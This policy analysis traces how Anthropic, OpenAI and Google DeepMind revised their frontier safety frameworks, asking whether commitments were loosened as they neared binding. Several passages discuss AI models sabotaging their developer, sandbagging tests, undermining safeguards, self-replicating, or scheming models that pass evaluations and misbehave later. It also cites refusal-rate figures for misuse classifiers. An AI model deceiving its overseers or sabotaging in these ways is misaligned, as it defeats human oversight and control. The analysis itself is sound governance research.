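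The median company scored 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and combining the best practices would give 75%. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

These results don't fit well with the claim that developers tighten commitments where it is cheap. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and a large AI developer could pay for both with a tiny part of its computing budget. If low cost were enough, most frameworks would probably promise them by now. Companies may hesitate to do so because a truly independent auditor's findings can delay a launch, not because of the salaries. Scores from a single point in time can't show whether this or simple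 neglect is the reason.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way, which let the researchers compare versions. They document changes at both companies that lowered scores, mainly vaguer thresholds and more discretionary wording. Zhu's counts for the same two revisions are less one-sided. At xAI there were 17 loosenings and 17 tightenings, including additions, and at Google DeepMind 17 and about 15. A list of the changes that lowered scores is useful for finding possible retreats, but it can't show how common they were.

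Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may have cut the public text but kept the practice, which is one reason they want companies to explain changes. They cite the long public explanation of Anthropic's version 3.0 as proof that developers can do better. Yet by Zhu's strict measure, that explanation did not identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. Anthropic explained why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but a reader would still have had to compare the old and new versions to find out which ones had changed.

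Newer versions of the frameworks still have some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that they had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides.

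## Anthropic, 2024 to 2025: revisions before stricter safeguards first applied

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times between September 2023 and May 2025. Eight days after the third revision, it applied the policy's stricter safeguards to a model for the first time. Over this period, Anthropic was getting closer to having to carry out commitments it had made about future models. If developers loosen commitments that are about to bind, these revisions should include examples.

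The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Until May 2025 all its models fell under ASL-2, which covers precautions such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 combines a deployment standard against persistent misuse with a security standard against more capable thieves. In 2023 Anthropic expected its main ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. That forecast predates all three revisions, so a coder can use it to judge, without hindsight, whether those commitments were likely to bind.

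### October 2024: from a pause to interim measures

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. It designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the dangerous level. If a model triggered one before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test proved overcautious, it would write a better one and update the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the dangerous level, it would not resume training until the measures were in place.

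Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this sequence with the waiver that let two executives approve interim measures, as long as they "provide the same level of assurance as the relevant ASL-3 Standard". These measures could include blocking some of the model's answers, substituting a weaker model on certain subjects or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete the weights, though it expected this to be rare.

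Anthropic kept a narrower pause commitment, under which it would not train a model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. It dropped its commitment to halt automatically after a triggered test and its promise to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause. It replaced the financial promise with a commitment to set expectations with internal stakeholders. The financial promise could have cost money even if no model ever triggered a halt, because the company might have had to hold reserves or borrow less.

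Anthropic also widened the exception that allowed it to loosen its restrictions. In 2023 it could envisage loosening them substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. It said that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse dangerous models of its own. Under version 2.0, it might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The wider exception made the policy's other commitments less demanding. In version 3.0, in 2026, Anthropic removed the remaining pause commitments.

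Zhu counts 47 commitments loosened, 10 strengthened and 22 added in version 2.0. By this count, Anthropic loosened 64% of the 73 commitments in version 1.0 and left 16 materially unchanged. Some of the loosening reflects a change in drafting. Anthropic replaced lists of specific measures with broader standards that it would have to show it had met, arguing that detailed rules go out of date. Meeting these standards may take much the same work as carrying out the original measures.

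The change to ASL-3 security is harder to explain as a matter of drafting. Version 1.0 required security good enough that states could not steal the model weights "without significant expense". Version 2.0 still covered broad, untargeted state hacking, but excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Protection against a determined state is among the most expensive things a framework can require. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 controls on the same day as version 2.0 and was already building some of them, so the standard was probably less than a year from applying.

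Anthropic also stopped treating a certain level of autonomy as a trigger for ASL-3. Under version 1.0, a model reached that level if it passed at least half of a set of tasks that each take an expert two to eight hours. In version 2.0, a similar level became a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more tests, and Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready by then. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought such abilities warranted ASL-3. Neither version records how close Anthropic's models were to these levels.

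### The evaluation that was three days late

Version 1.0 required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had completed its latest tests three days late. It wrote that the extra days had let its teams draw out the model's abilities better. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

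The same review listed three other lapses. Anthropic had replaced the autonomy tasks without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage arguably required an update. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that version 1.0 called for. Version 2.0 resolved the ambiguity. It also removed the fixed margin, because Anthropic did not think the science could support a precise one. The company began to track the missing techniques.

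Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days and then doubled the interval between tests, which invites suspicion because a few days' grace would have prevented another such breach. But its reason is plausible, since a team that must deliver results every quarter has less time to build better tests. Anthropic also reported the lapse itself, and outsiders would probably not have known about it otherwise. The fourfold trigger remained, so a large jump in capability would still prompt tests. The longer interval mostly saved staff time, and the old one, like Microsoft's review interval, was probably not binding.

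### March 2025: distant thresholds and a dropped promise

The changelog in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also covers version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025 and added a threshold for models that substantially help moderately resourced states to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's definition, a model reaches this threshold if it can raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team.

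No model was near the new threshold. Anthropic had judged its most recent model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sufficiently far below even the existing threshold for helping people with basic technical training. It warned, however, that future models would soon approach or cross that existing threshold. In May it determined that the next model, Claude Opus 4, did not need ASL-4 safeguards, the level it expected the new threshold to require.

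Anthropic had not yet specified those safeguards, but they could eventually be very expensive. In its 2023 sketch of ASL-4, it imagined security beyond that of the strongest technology companies, perhaps including the kind of secure rooms that intelligence agencies use, and several years of advance planning. Because the threshold was still distant, the addition cost Anthropic little at the time.

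Anthropic also split its AI research threshold in two. In version 2.0, a single threshold had covered both a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company and one that dramatically accelerated AI progress. The upper threshold now required effective compute to grow as much in one year as it would in two years at the average pace of 2018 to early 2024, or roughly a thousandfold.

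| Ability | Duties in version 2.0 | Duties from version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Automating an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security; protection against states and an affirmative case expected | ASL-3 security; affirmative case promised |
| Dramatically accelerating AI progress | The same, with protection against states especially likely | At least ASL-4 security, which protects against states; affirmative case expected |

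Anthropic made the upper threshold stricter. At the lower one, it turned the written affirmative case into a firm promise but dropped its expectation of security against states. Writing that case takes much less work than the security programme that might have been required.

A pilot report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4 gives some idea of the work an affirmative case requires (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic prepared it although the model had not crossed the lower threshold. The company stopped gathering evidence on 20 August and finalised the report on 26 October, with a review by METR. The report took months of specialist work, a much smaller burden than a halt. An affirmative case could be far more burdensome if it exposed risks that Anthropic then had to reduce. A coder using the evidence available in March 2025 would probably have judged the lower threshold distant, but by February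 2026 the company was finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed it.

The same revision removed a 2023 promise that would soon have applied, to define ASL-4 evaluations before training the first ASL-3 model. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 thresholds and check any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards against them before release. Version 2.1 replaced the original promise with a commitment to reconsider all thresholds whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that a company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic assessed Opus 4 against its higher thresholds anyway, so keeping the promise would mainly have meant settling and publishing the evaluations earlier.

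### 14 May 2025: which insiders no longer counted

Version 2.2 changed one footnote, which defines the employees against whom ASL-3 security has to protect the weights.

| Insider | Before 14 May | From 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process the weights, and cannot request it | Covered | Covered |
| Has lasting access to those systems, or can request temporary access | Covered | Excluded |
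| Compromised by a state, but not highly sophisticated | Covered | Excluded |
| Highly sophisticated and compromised by a state | Excluded | Excluded |

Anthropic calls the people in the second row "sophisticated insiders", but it defines them by their access, not their skill. The group includes an ordinary engineer who can request an hour of access to a relevant system.

Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security. It argued that the danger from amateur weapon-makers comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they are more likely to get through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights therefore add little risk. For a model that automates AI research, Anthropic said the main danger is that the model will sabotage the company from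 within, which requires no theft.

Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, accused Anthropic in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* on 23 May of weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered. Organised criminals, against whom ASL-3 must still protect, often get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. Greenblatt also suggested that Anthropic might have fallen short of the old standard when it found that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but acknowledged that it might have complied through temporary measures.

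Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for amateur weapon-makers, and Greenblatt had some sympathy with it. It is weaker for AI research. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had expected the AI research threshold to require protection against theft by states, which makes sense only if theft matters. The company may have changed its mind for good reasons, but it didn't mention its earlier view in the changelog.

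The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic narrowed the footnote when it did. The basic concern about amateurs had not changed since October, so Anthropic could have made the change at any point. Its security staff may have noticed the mismatch only when they prepared to show compliance, or they may have found a gap that they could not close in time, but public documents don't show which.

### ASL-3 in force

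Anthropic announced the new safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold for helping people who have basic training make weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, showed smaller gains and did not approach the threshold.

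The best evidence against the hypothesis in this period is that Anthropic accepted expensive safeguards on its most capable model while it was still uncertain whether the model needed them. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to prepare these safeguards before it knew whether the next model would need them.

However, the company did not go far beyond its policy. Version 2.2 required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic called its decision precautionary and reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary, but until then they were compulsory. The decision is better described as keeping a binding commitment than as a voluntary step. It still took some restraint, because Anthropic's own executives judged whether the evidence was good enough and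 could have overstated it.

The security measures were substantial. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It had expected ASL-3 to require 5% to 10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and 5.2% did. Anyone who needed access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access was temporary. This rule guards against some of the insiders Anthropic had just excluded from the standard's scope, so in at least that respect it did more than it had committed to.

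### What the classifiers cost

The main deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that block dangerous material in users' requests and the main model's answers. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The narrower scope kept down the number of blocked requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a research version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. At launch in May, Anthropic called the extra computing "moderate" and reported significantly fewer false alarms than in the research version, but gave no numbers for either.

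The extra computing the classifiers required then fell sharply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A first check that used little computing passed about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. The new system needed 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation and refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Some refusals in both studies may have been correct, so the refusal rates are upper limits on wrongly refused requests. They also average over all users, and a biologist will trigger the filter far more often than someone asking for a recipe.

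The commitment itself may have produced part of this saving. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 deployment standard. If so, a coder who estimated the commitment's long-term cost from the technology of early 2025 would have overstated it.

### How the changes code

The table uses the earlier rule to decide which commitments were binding. It shows the burden on Anthropic in the twelve months after each revision, except where the entry depends on a trigger.

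| Revision | Change | Direction | Incremental cost | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Automatic training halt narrowed | Loosened | High if triggered | Unclear |
| Oct 2024 | Targeted state attacks excluded from ASL-3 security | Loosened | High | Probably |
| Oct 2024 | Autonomy threshold turned into a checkpoint | Loosened | High if triggered | Unknown |
| Oct 2024 | Test interval doubled | Loosened | Low | No |
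| Oct 2024 | Exception for careless competitors widened | Loosened | Low at first | No |
| Oct 2024 | Internal reports and yearly outside compliance review | Added | Low | No |
| Mar 2025 | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Added | Low at first | No |
| Mar 2025 | ASL-4 security for dramatic acceleration | Strengthened | Low at first | No |
| Mar 2025 | Affirmative case promised, state-level security no longer expected | Mixed | Moderate | Probably not |
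| Mar 2025 | Promise to define ASL-4 evaluations first | Loosened | Low to moderate | Unclear |
| May 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Loosened | Unknown, possibly high | Probably |

It is unclear whether the training halt would have bound Anthropic, because it applied only if a model triggered the tests while the safeguards were unfinished. By October 2024 a model was likely to trigger the tests, but Anthropic was already working on the safeguards. The insider exclusion was nearly certain to apply because the company had already decided to use ASL-3 for its next top model. The size of the burden depends on how many employees could request access and how much the two-person rule already achieved, neither of which is public.

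None of the added or strengthened commitments was clearly binding, which fits the hypothesis that developers tighten commitments where doing so constrains them little. Of the seven loosenings, two probably affected binding commitments, two did not, and three are uncertain. These proportions mean little because they cover only the most consequential changes and Zhu did not trace the two 2025 revisions.

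The commitments that Anthropic kept are more informative. Version 2.0 set seven criteria for ASL-3 deployment and four for ASL-3 security, on matters such as expert attempts to break the safeguards, rapid repair of weaknesses and outside audits. All eleven remained, with the same wording, when the standards first applied seven months later. During that time Anthropic loosened one part of ASL-3, the definition of an insider, which may have been the hardest part to meet.

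## OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework

When OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, it expected to need its stricter safeguards against biological misuse soon but had not yet had to use them. Anthropic was in much the same position that spring, but it edited its policy in small steps that year, while OpenAI rewrote almost everything at once. OpenAI loosened 30 of the 41 commitments in the first version, strengthened 2 and added 10, by Zhu's count.

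In that first version, labelled a Beta, OpenAI (2023) tracked four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy. It scored each model Low, Medium, High or Critical on each risk, both with and without safeguards. In version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and uses only the High and Critical levels.

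### How near the models were to each threshold

The ratings below come from OpenAI's system cards for o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5, and o3 and o4-mini. The o3 and o4-mini card was the first that OpenAI issued under version 2 of the framework.

| Model | Biology | Persuasion | Cybersecurity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, before safeguards | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Deep research (Feb 2025) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
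| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3 and o4-mini (Apr 2025) | Below High | Not rated | Below High | Below High (self-improvement) |

These ratings don't show how close the models were to High, which varied widely. In biology, OpenAI wrote in February that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. It repeated the warning in the April card.

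OpenAI gave no such warning about persuasion. In its main persuasion test, human graders compared arguments written by models with arguments people had posted on a Reddit debating forum. The models' arguments beat a randomly chosen human one about 80% to 90% of the time. But the Beta set its High threshold at the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent", which is a much higher bar than writing a more persuasive argument than a Reddit user.

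Deep research was the first model OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity. In April 2025, o3 solved 59% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges when given twelve attempts at each, but neither o3 nor o4-mini could complete an attack on a simulated network, even with hints. Someone classifying these thresholds that month would therefore have judged the biology threshold very likely to be reached within twelve months, the persuasion threshold unlikely, and the cybersecurity threshold uncertain.

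### The Medium rule

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above Medium risk and would now consider releasing High-risk ones. This makes the change sound larger than it was, because the Beta's limit applied to the score after mitigation. OpenAI could already release a model with High abilities if its safeguards brought the score down to Medium. The Beta suggested, for example, giving access only to trusted users. Under version 2, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it.

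In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz calls this "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but says it is not a functional change. Both judgements make sense, because the Beta didn't specify how OpenAI would get a model from High to Medium. Mowshowitz had hoped the company would conclude that it couldn't do so with existing methods, but Version 2 ended that hope by listing safeguards that OpenAI evidently considers adequate.

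The larger change is in how OpenAI decides whether its safeguards work. Under the Beta, it reran its tests of dangerous abilities on the model with safeguards in place. A model that refuses to answer does badly on such a test, even if a user with a jailbreak could get the answers. For example, without safety training, the deep research model scored above 20% on questions about each stage of making a biological threat, while the released version refused and scored zero on the physical steps. OpenAI now calls the old method flawed, and Stein-Perlman, a critic of the company, calls it "totally inadequate" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

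Version 2 requires OpenAI to identify the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, and decide how to measure whether those safeguards are effective. That is probably harder to satisfy than the old test. But OpenAI also replaced a fixed ceiling with a judgement about what is sufficient, and Stein-Perlman complains that it never explains how much assurance would be enough.

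Whether OpenAI loosened its rule therefore depends on how it would have applied the Beta to its first High model. If refusals had been enough, the old rule would have been easy to meet and the new one is stricter. If the company had required strong evidence that the risk had fallen to Medium, the new one is looser. The old rule had not constrained any of the models in the table (o3-mini, for example, was at Medium even before safeguards), but it was about to matter in biology.

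OpenAI also redefined High in biology. It now measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the standard doesn't loosen as public AI models improve. But it dropped a second way for a model to reach High, which was to enable an expert to develop a novel threat. (Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat still counts as Critical.) Mowshowitz considers the new thresholds stronger overall. OpenAI's models were probably not close to meeting the dropped criterion, since outside experts who examined 31 attempts to design novel threats with deep research found none that reached High. The models were close to meeting the criterion about novices, which OpenAI kept.

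### Persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It said that version 2 covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion does not meet its criteria. One criterion is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI would instead address persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

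Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. Under the Beta, a Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and society could hardly be expected to cope with that by itself. The harm might also be impossible to remedy in practice, because people the model had persuaded would not want to stop it. Stein-Perlman thinks dropping the category was right but has some concern about models that manipulate or deceive. Goldman and Kahn quote an anonymous researcher who pointed out that persuasion is hard to test before release.

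Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Her concern is close to the hypothesis that developers loosen commitments where they bind. Recent OpenAI models had risen to Medium on persuasion, as Axios noted. But they were closer to High in biology, and OpenAI kept that category. If OpenAI had been dropping risks because its models were approaching the thresholds, biology would have been the obvious one to drop.

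The timing also suggests another explanation, since OpenAI had announced in February that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. Its reason was that real influence campaigns depend on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure as well as good arguments. Its tests also gave inconsistent results. In a game where one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword, o3-mini won 62% of the time and deep research 24%.

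If OpenAI had kept the persuasion category, it would have had to do little more in the following year than run the tests. A High rating would have required safeguards, which would probably have annoyed many legitimate customers because persuasive writing is an ordinary use of a chatbot. Dropping the category removed that risk, but nothing in OpenAI's system cards suggests that a High rating was near.

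### Rivals, derived models and outside testers

Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. The Beta had no such exception. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and lowering its safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

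Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz are more favourable. Mowshowitz argues that the clause reduces what a reckless company gains by going first, and would like OpenAI to be required to name that company. Stein-Perlman welcomes the duty to publish but doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival.

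The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that reviews the tests and safeguards, also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore influence its recommendation without any public acknowledgement. Neither provision lightened OpenAI's obligations in April 2025, because it had no High model to safeguard. Like the exception that Anthropic widened in October 2024, both provisions make other commitments easier to keep later.

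According to a footnote in version 2, a model derived from one that OpenAI has already found to be below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. OpenAI might derive a model by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate the original), fine-tuning (training the original further for a particular purpose) or quantisation (storing its weights less precisely to save memory). In the Beta, OpenAI had promised to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, to find the worst that a model could do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models.

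This loosening mattered immediately because OpenAI was releasing models more often than ever, and each extra round of tests takes staff time and may delay a launch. Stein-Perlman says that the company had already been ignoring the promise about fine-tuned versions. If so, deleting the promise didn't change what OpenAI did, but the promise was still potentially binding because honoring it would have required more testing. It is hard to say whether that testing would have changed a release decision. The footnote's exemption doesn't cover models derived from one that has reached High.

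In the Beta, OpenAI promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access for model releases. Under version 2, OpenAI works with third parties if it decides that a model warrants it and if testing is "available and feasible". It still gave outsiders access in the month it published version 2. METR spent 15 days testing early versions of o3 and o4-mini, and the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute also received early access. The old promise therefore required little beyond what OpenAI was doing voluntarily.

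OpenAI had also promised independent audits of its risk scores, which version 2 does not require. Stein-Perlman says OpenAI had ignored this promise as well, and calls the new text "weaker but more honest". An audit might have delayed a launch, but the Beta let OpenAI's advisory group decide how often to hold audits, so the company could have kept the burden small.

OpenAI also loosened some commitments that were clearly easy to keep. It gave lower priority to emergency drills, which the Beta had recommended at least once a year, and it left out the Preparedness team's monthly report to the leadership and the board. Neither the drills nor the reports would have constrained training or release by themselves.

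### What OpenAI added

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents Safeguards Reports as one of the main improvements. For a model with High capability, each report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report before recommending whether to release the model. OpenAI acknowledges that Anthropic's policy has a similar idea. Writing the report is not very expensive, but finding out that a safeguard fails could be. Because OpenAI expected its models to reach High capability in biology soon, the reports were one of the few additions likely to affect a release within a year.

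Version 2 also covers misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. The Beta had a single sentence on this, which applied only at the Critical level. OpenAI now requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model with High cybersecurity abilities at large scale internally. This could be burdensome, because developers rely on their own models for research.

Stein-Perlman considers this much better than the old sentence but sees two weaknesses. Only cybersecurity clearly triggers the requirement, and even that may depend on whether the model can also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI also seems willing to accept good behaviour in tests as evidence of alignment, although a scheming model could pass them and do harm only rarely afterwards.

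The research categories demand less. OpenAI promises to study these risks, work on ways of measuring them and share summaries "where feasible", but it sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. There are five:

- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

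The rewrite loosened OpenAI's commitment on replication, although Axios reported replication as a new category. Under the Beta, a model that could survive and replicate profitably with minimal instruction was already Critical, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before developing it further. OpenAI argued that its understanding of how replication could cause harm was not yet mature enough for tracking. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees, citing a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were close to replicating on their own. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are closer to being real additions, though they require only some research from OpenAI.

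Under the Beta, a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws across "all software projects". Version 2 lowered this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". This small change of wording tightened the framework with little immediate burden in 2025, but it became important in September 2026, when Astra met the Critical threshold.

### When the High safeguards first applied

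OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, three months after the rewrite. It then applied them to the main reasoning model in GPT-5.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI first applied High safeguards in early 2026, to GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, describes that model as the first general-purpose one to have them. Both dates fall within twelve months of the rewrite, but only the first was reasonably predictable from the system cards available in April 2025.

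### Coding the rewrite

The table classifies the main changes using evidence from before or around the time of the rewrite. It has separate entries for the Medium rule and the Safeguards Reports, although they affect the same releases.

| Change | Direction | Incremental cost | Binding in April 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ceiling replaced by "sufficiently minimize" | Disputed | Low if refusals were enough, otherwise high | Trigger likely, burden disputed |
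| Persuasion dropped | Loosened | Low unless a model reached High | Probably not |
| Exception for a rival's release | Loosened | Low at first | No |
| Fewer tests of fine-tuned and derived models | Loosened | Moderate | Possibly |
| External access made discretionary | Loosened | Low | No |
| Independent audits no longer promised | Loosened | Low to moderate | Unclear |
| Replication moved to research | Loosened | High if triggered | Unclear |
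| Drills and monthly reports | Loosened | Low | No |
| Safeguards Reports | Added | Moderate | Probably, in biology |
| Misalignment safeguards for internal use | Added | High if triggered | Unclear |
| Sandbagging and undermining safeguards studied | Added | Low | No |
| Critical cybersecurity threshold lowered | Strengthened | Low at first | No |

None of the seven commitments that OpenAI clearly loosened was clearly binding, and at least three were easy to keep. OpenAI seems to have loosened commitments throughout the document, whether or not they constrained it. The main uncertainty is whether the change to the Medium rule was a loosening. If it was, OpenAI relaxed its most important release condition a few months before it would have applied, as the hypothesis predicts. If the new test is stricter, OpenAI made a burdensome commitment tighter when it was about to bind.

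The changelog doesn't settle the question, because the changes it left out were not consistently the more burdensome ones. Of the 42 material changes, Zhu found that OpenAI clearly announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. OpenAI announced the end of persuasion tracking and the exception for rivals, but not the footnote on derived models or the weaker promise of access.

Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz both doubt that either version could constrain OpenAI at all. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse it. On that view, no commitment in the table binds OpenAI, because its leadership can set any of them aside. The release of ChatGPT agent is some evidence against this, because OpenAI applied the High safeguards even though it could have argued that the model had not been shown to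 need them.

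## Google DeepMind: new risk domains, a vaguer research threshold and higher security

Google DeepMind loosened about half of its existing commitments in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), issued in September 2025. Zhu counts 17 loosened, 7 strengthened and 8 added. In version 3.1 (2026), issued the following April, the company loosened only 6, strengthened 10 and added 11. The April revision contradicts the cost-asymmetry hypothesis only if some of the new or strengthened commitments were burdensome.

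Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one, which should be low enough that no model reaches the critical level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company must assess how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response plan. The heavier obligations, a recommended level of security and a safety case, begin at the critical level. A safety case is a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

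### How close the Gemini models were

The results below come from two Google DeepMind documents, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published seven weeks before version 3.0, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published about two months after it.

| Risk | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Aug 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Alert; critical level not ruled out | No alert |
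| Major cyberattacks | Alert | Alert |
| AI research | No alert | Substantially below alert |
| Manipulation | Not yet a domain | Not near alert |
| Stealth / situational awareness | Solved 1 of 4 / 3 of 11 tests | Solved 1 of 4 / 3 of 11 tests |

Fifteen internal and outside experts tested Deep Think on specific CBRN attack scenarios. They estimated that it gave substantially more help than web searches with some parts of an attack. Google DeepMind released the model with extra safeguards and an internal safety case while it studied whether the model had reached the critical level.

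Gemini 3 Pro was close to the cyber threshold too. It solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 new challenges that simulate a complete attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

A model's ability to do AI research is harder to judge. Google DeepMind tests it with RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. Deep Think averaged 0.96 on a scale where 1 matches a reference solution written by a human. This was below the company's alert threshold, and the company considers the tasks simpler than real research.

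### September 2025: the research threshold

Under version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025), a model reached the lower research threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 requires that the model has "been used" in this way, and it compares progress with "historical rates" instead.

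Because the new threshold drops "can", it no longer covers a model that could double the pace of research but that nobody has yet used to do so. The removal of "2x" has attracted the most attention, but the figure was only an example. Google DeepMind could already have argued that an acceleration of 1.8 times was substantial, or that it wasn't. Still, without the number and the dates, outsiders have less to hold the company to.

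Google DeepMind gives a partial reason for relying on observed progress. It doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence. This makes sense for measuring acceleration but less for security, because by the time the acceleration is visible, the company may have been using the model for months without the protection the threshold requires. An alert could prompt it to act earlier, but the company decides how much earlier.

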